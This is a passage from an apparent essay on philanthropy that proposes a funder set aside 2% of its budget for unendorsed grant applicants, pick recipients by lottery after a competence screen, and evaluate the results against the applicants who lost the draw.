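Suppose Coefficient reserved 2% of its $1 billion for applicants whom nobody in the field had endorsed. That would pay for 200 grants of $100,000. If 1,000 people applied and each application took an hour to check for basic competence and obvious danger, one grantmaker could screen them all in a little over half a year of full-time work. If 400 passed, Coefficient could then choose the 200 recipients by lottery.

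The real cost would be higher, because legal and administrative work grows with the number of grants, as the commenter Jay K pointed out on Muehlhauser's post. Some of the money would also go to weak projects and a little to dishonest people. Hazell found most applicants relatively honest but met some he called grifters, and a fund that advertised that it didn't ask for references would attract more of them. Paying in instalments would limit the loss, and Coefficient could exclude any project whose failure might do serious harm.

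The main reason not to create such a fund is that its average grant might well be worse than one that came with a good endorsement. Nobody yet knows how much worse. Coefficient could compare the winners' work with that of the 200 people who passed the check but lost the draw, to see what similar applicants do without the money, and with that of endorsed applicants who had received grants of the same size. If the winners did about as well as the endorsed applicants, Coefficient would have reason to reserve much more than 2%.
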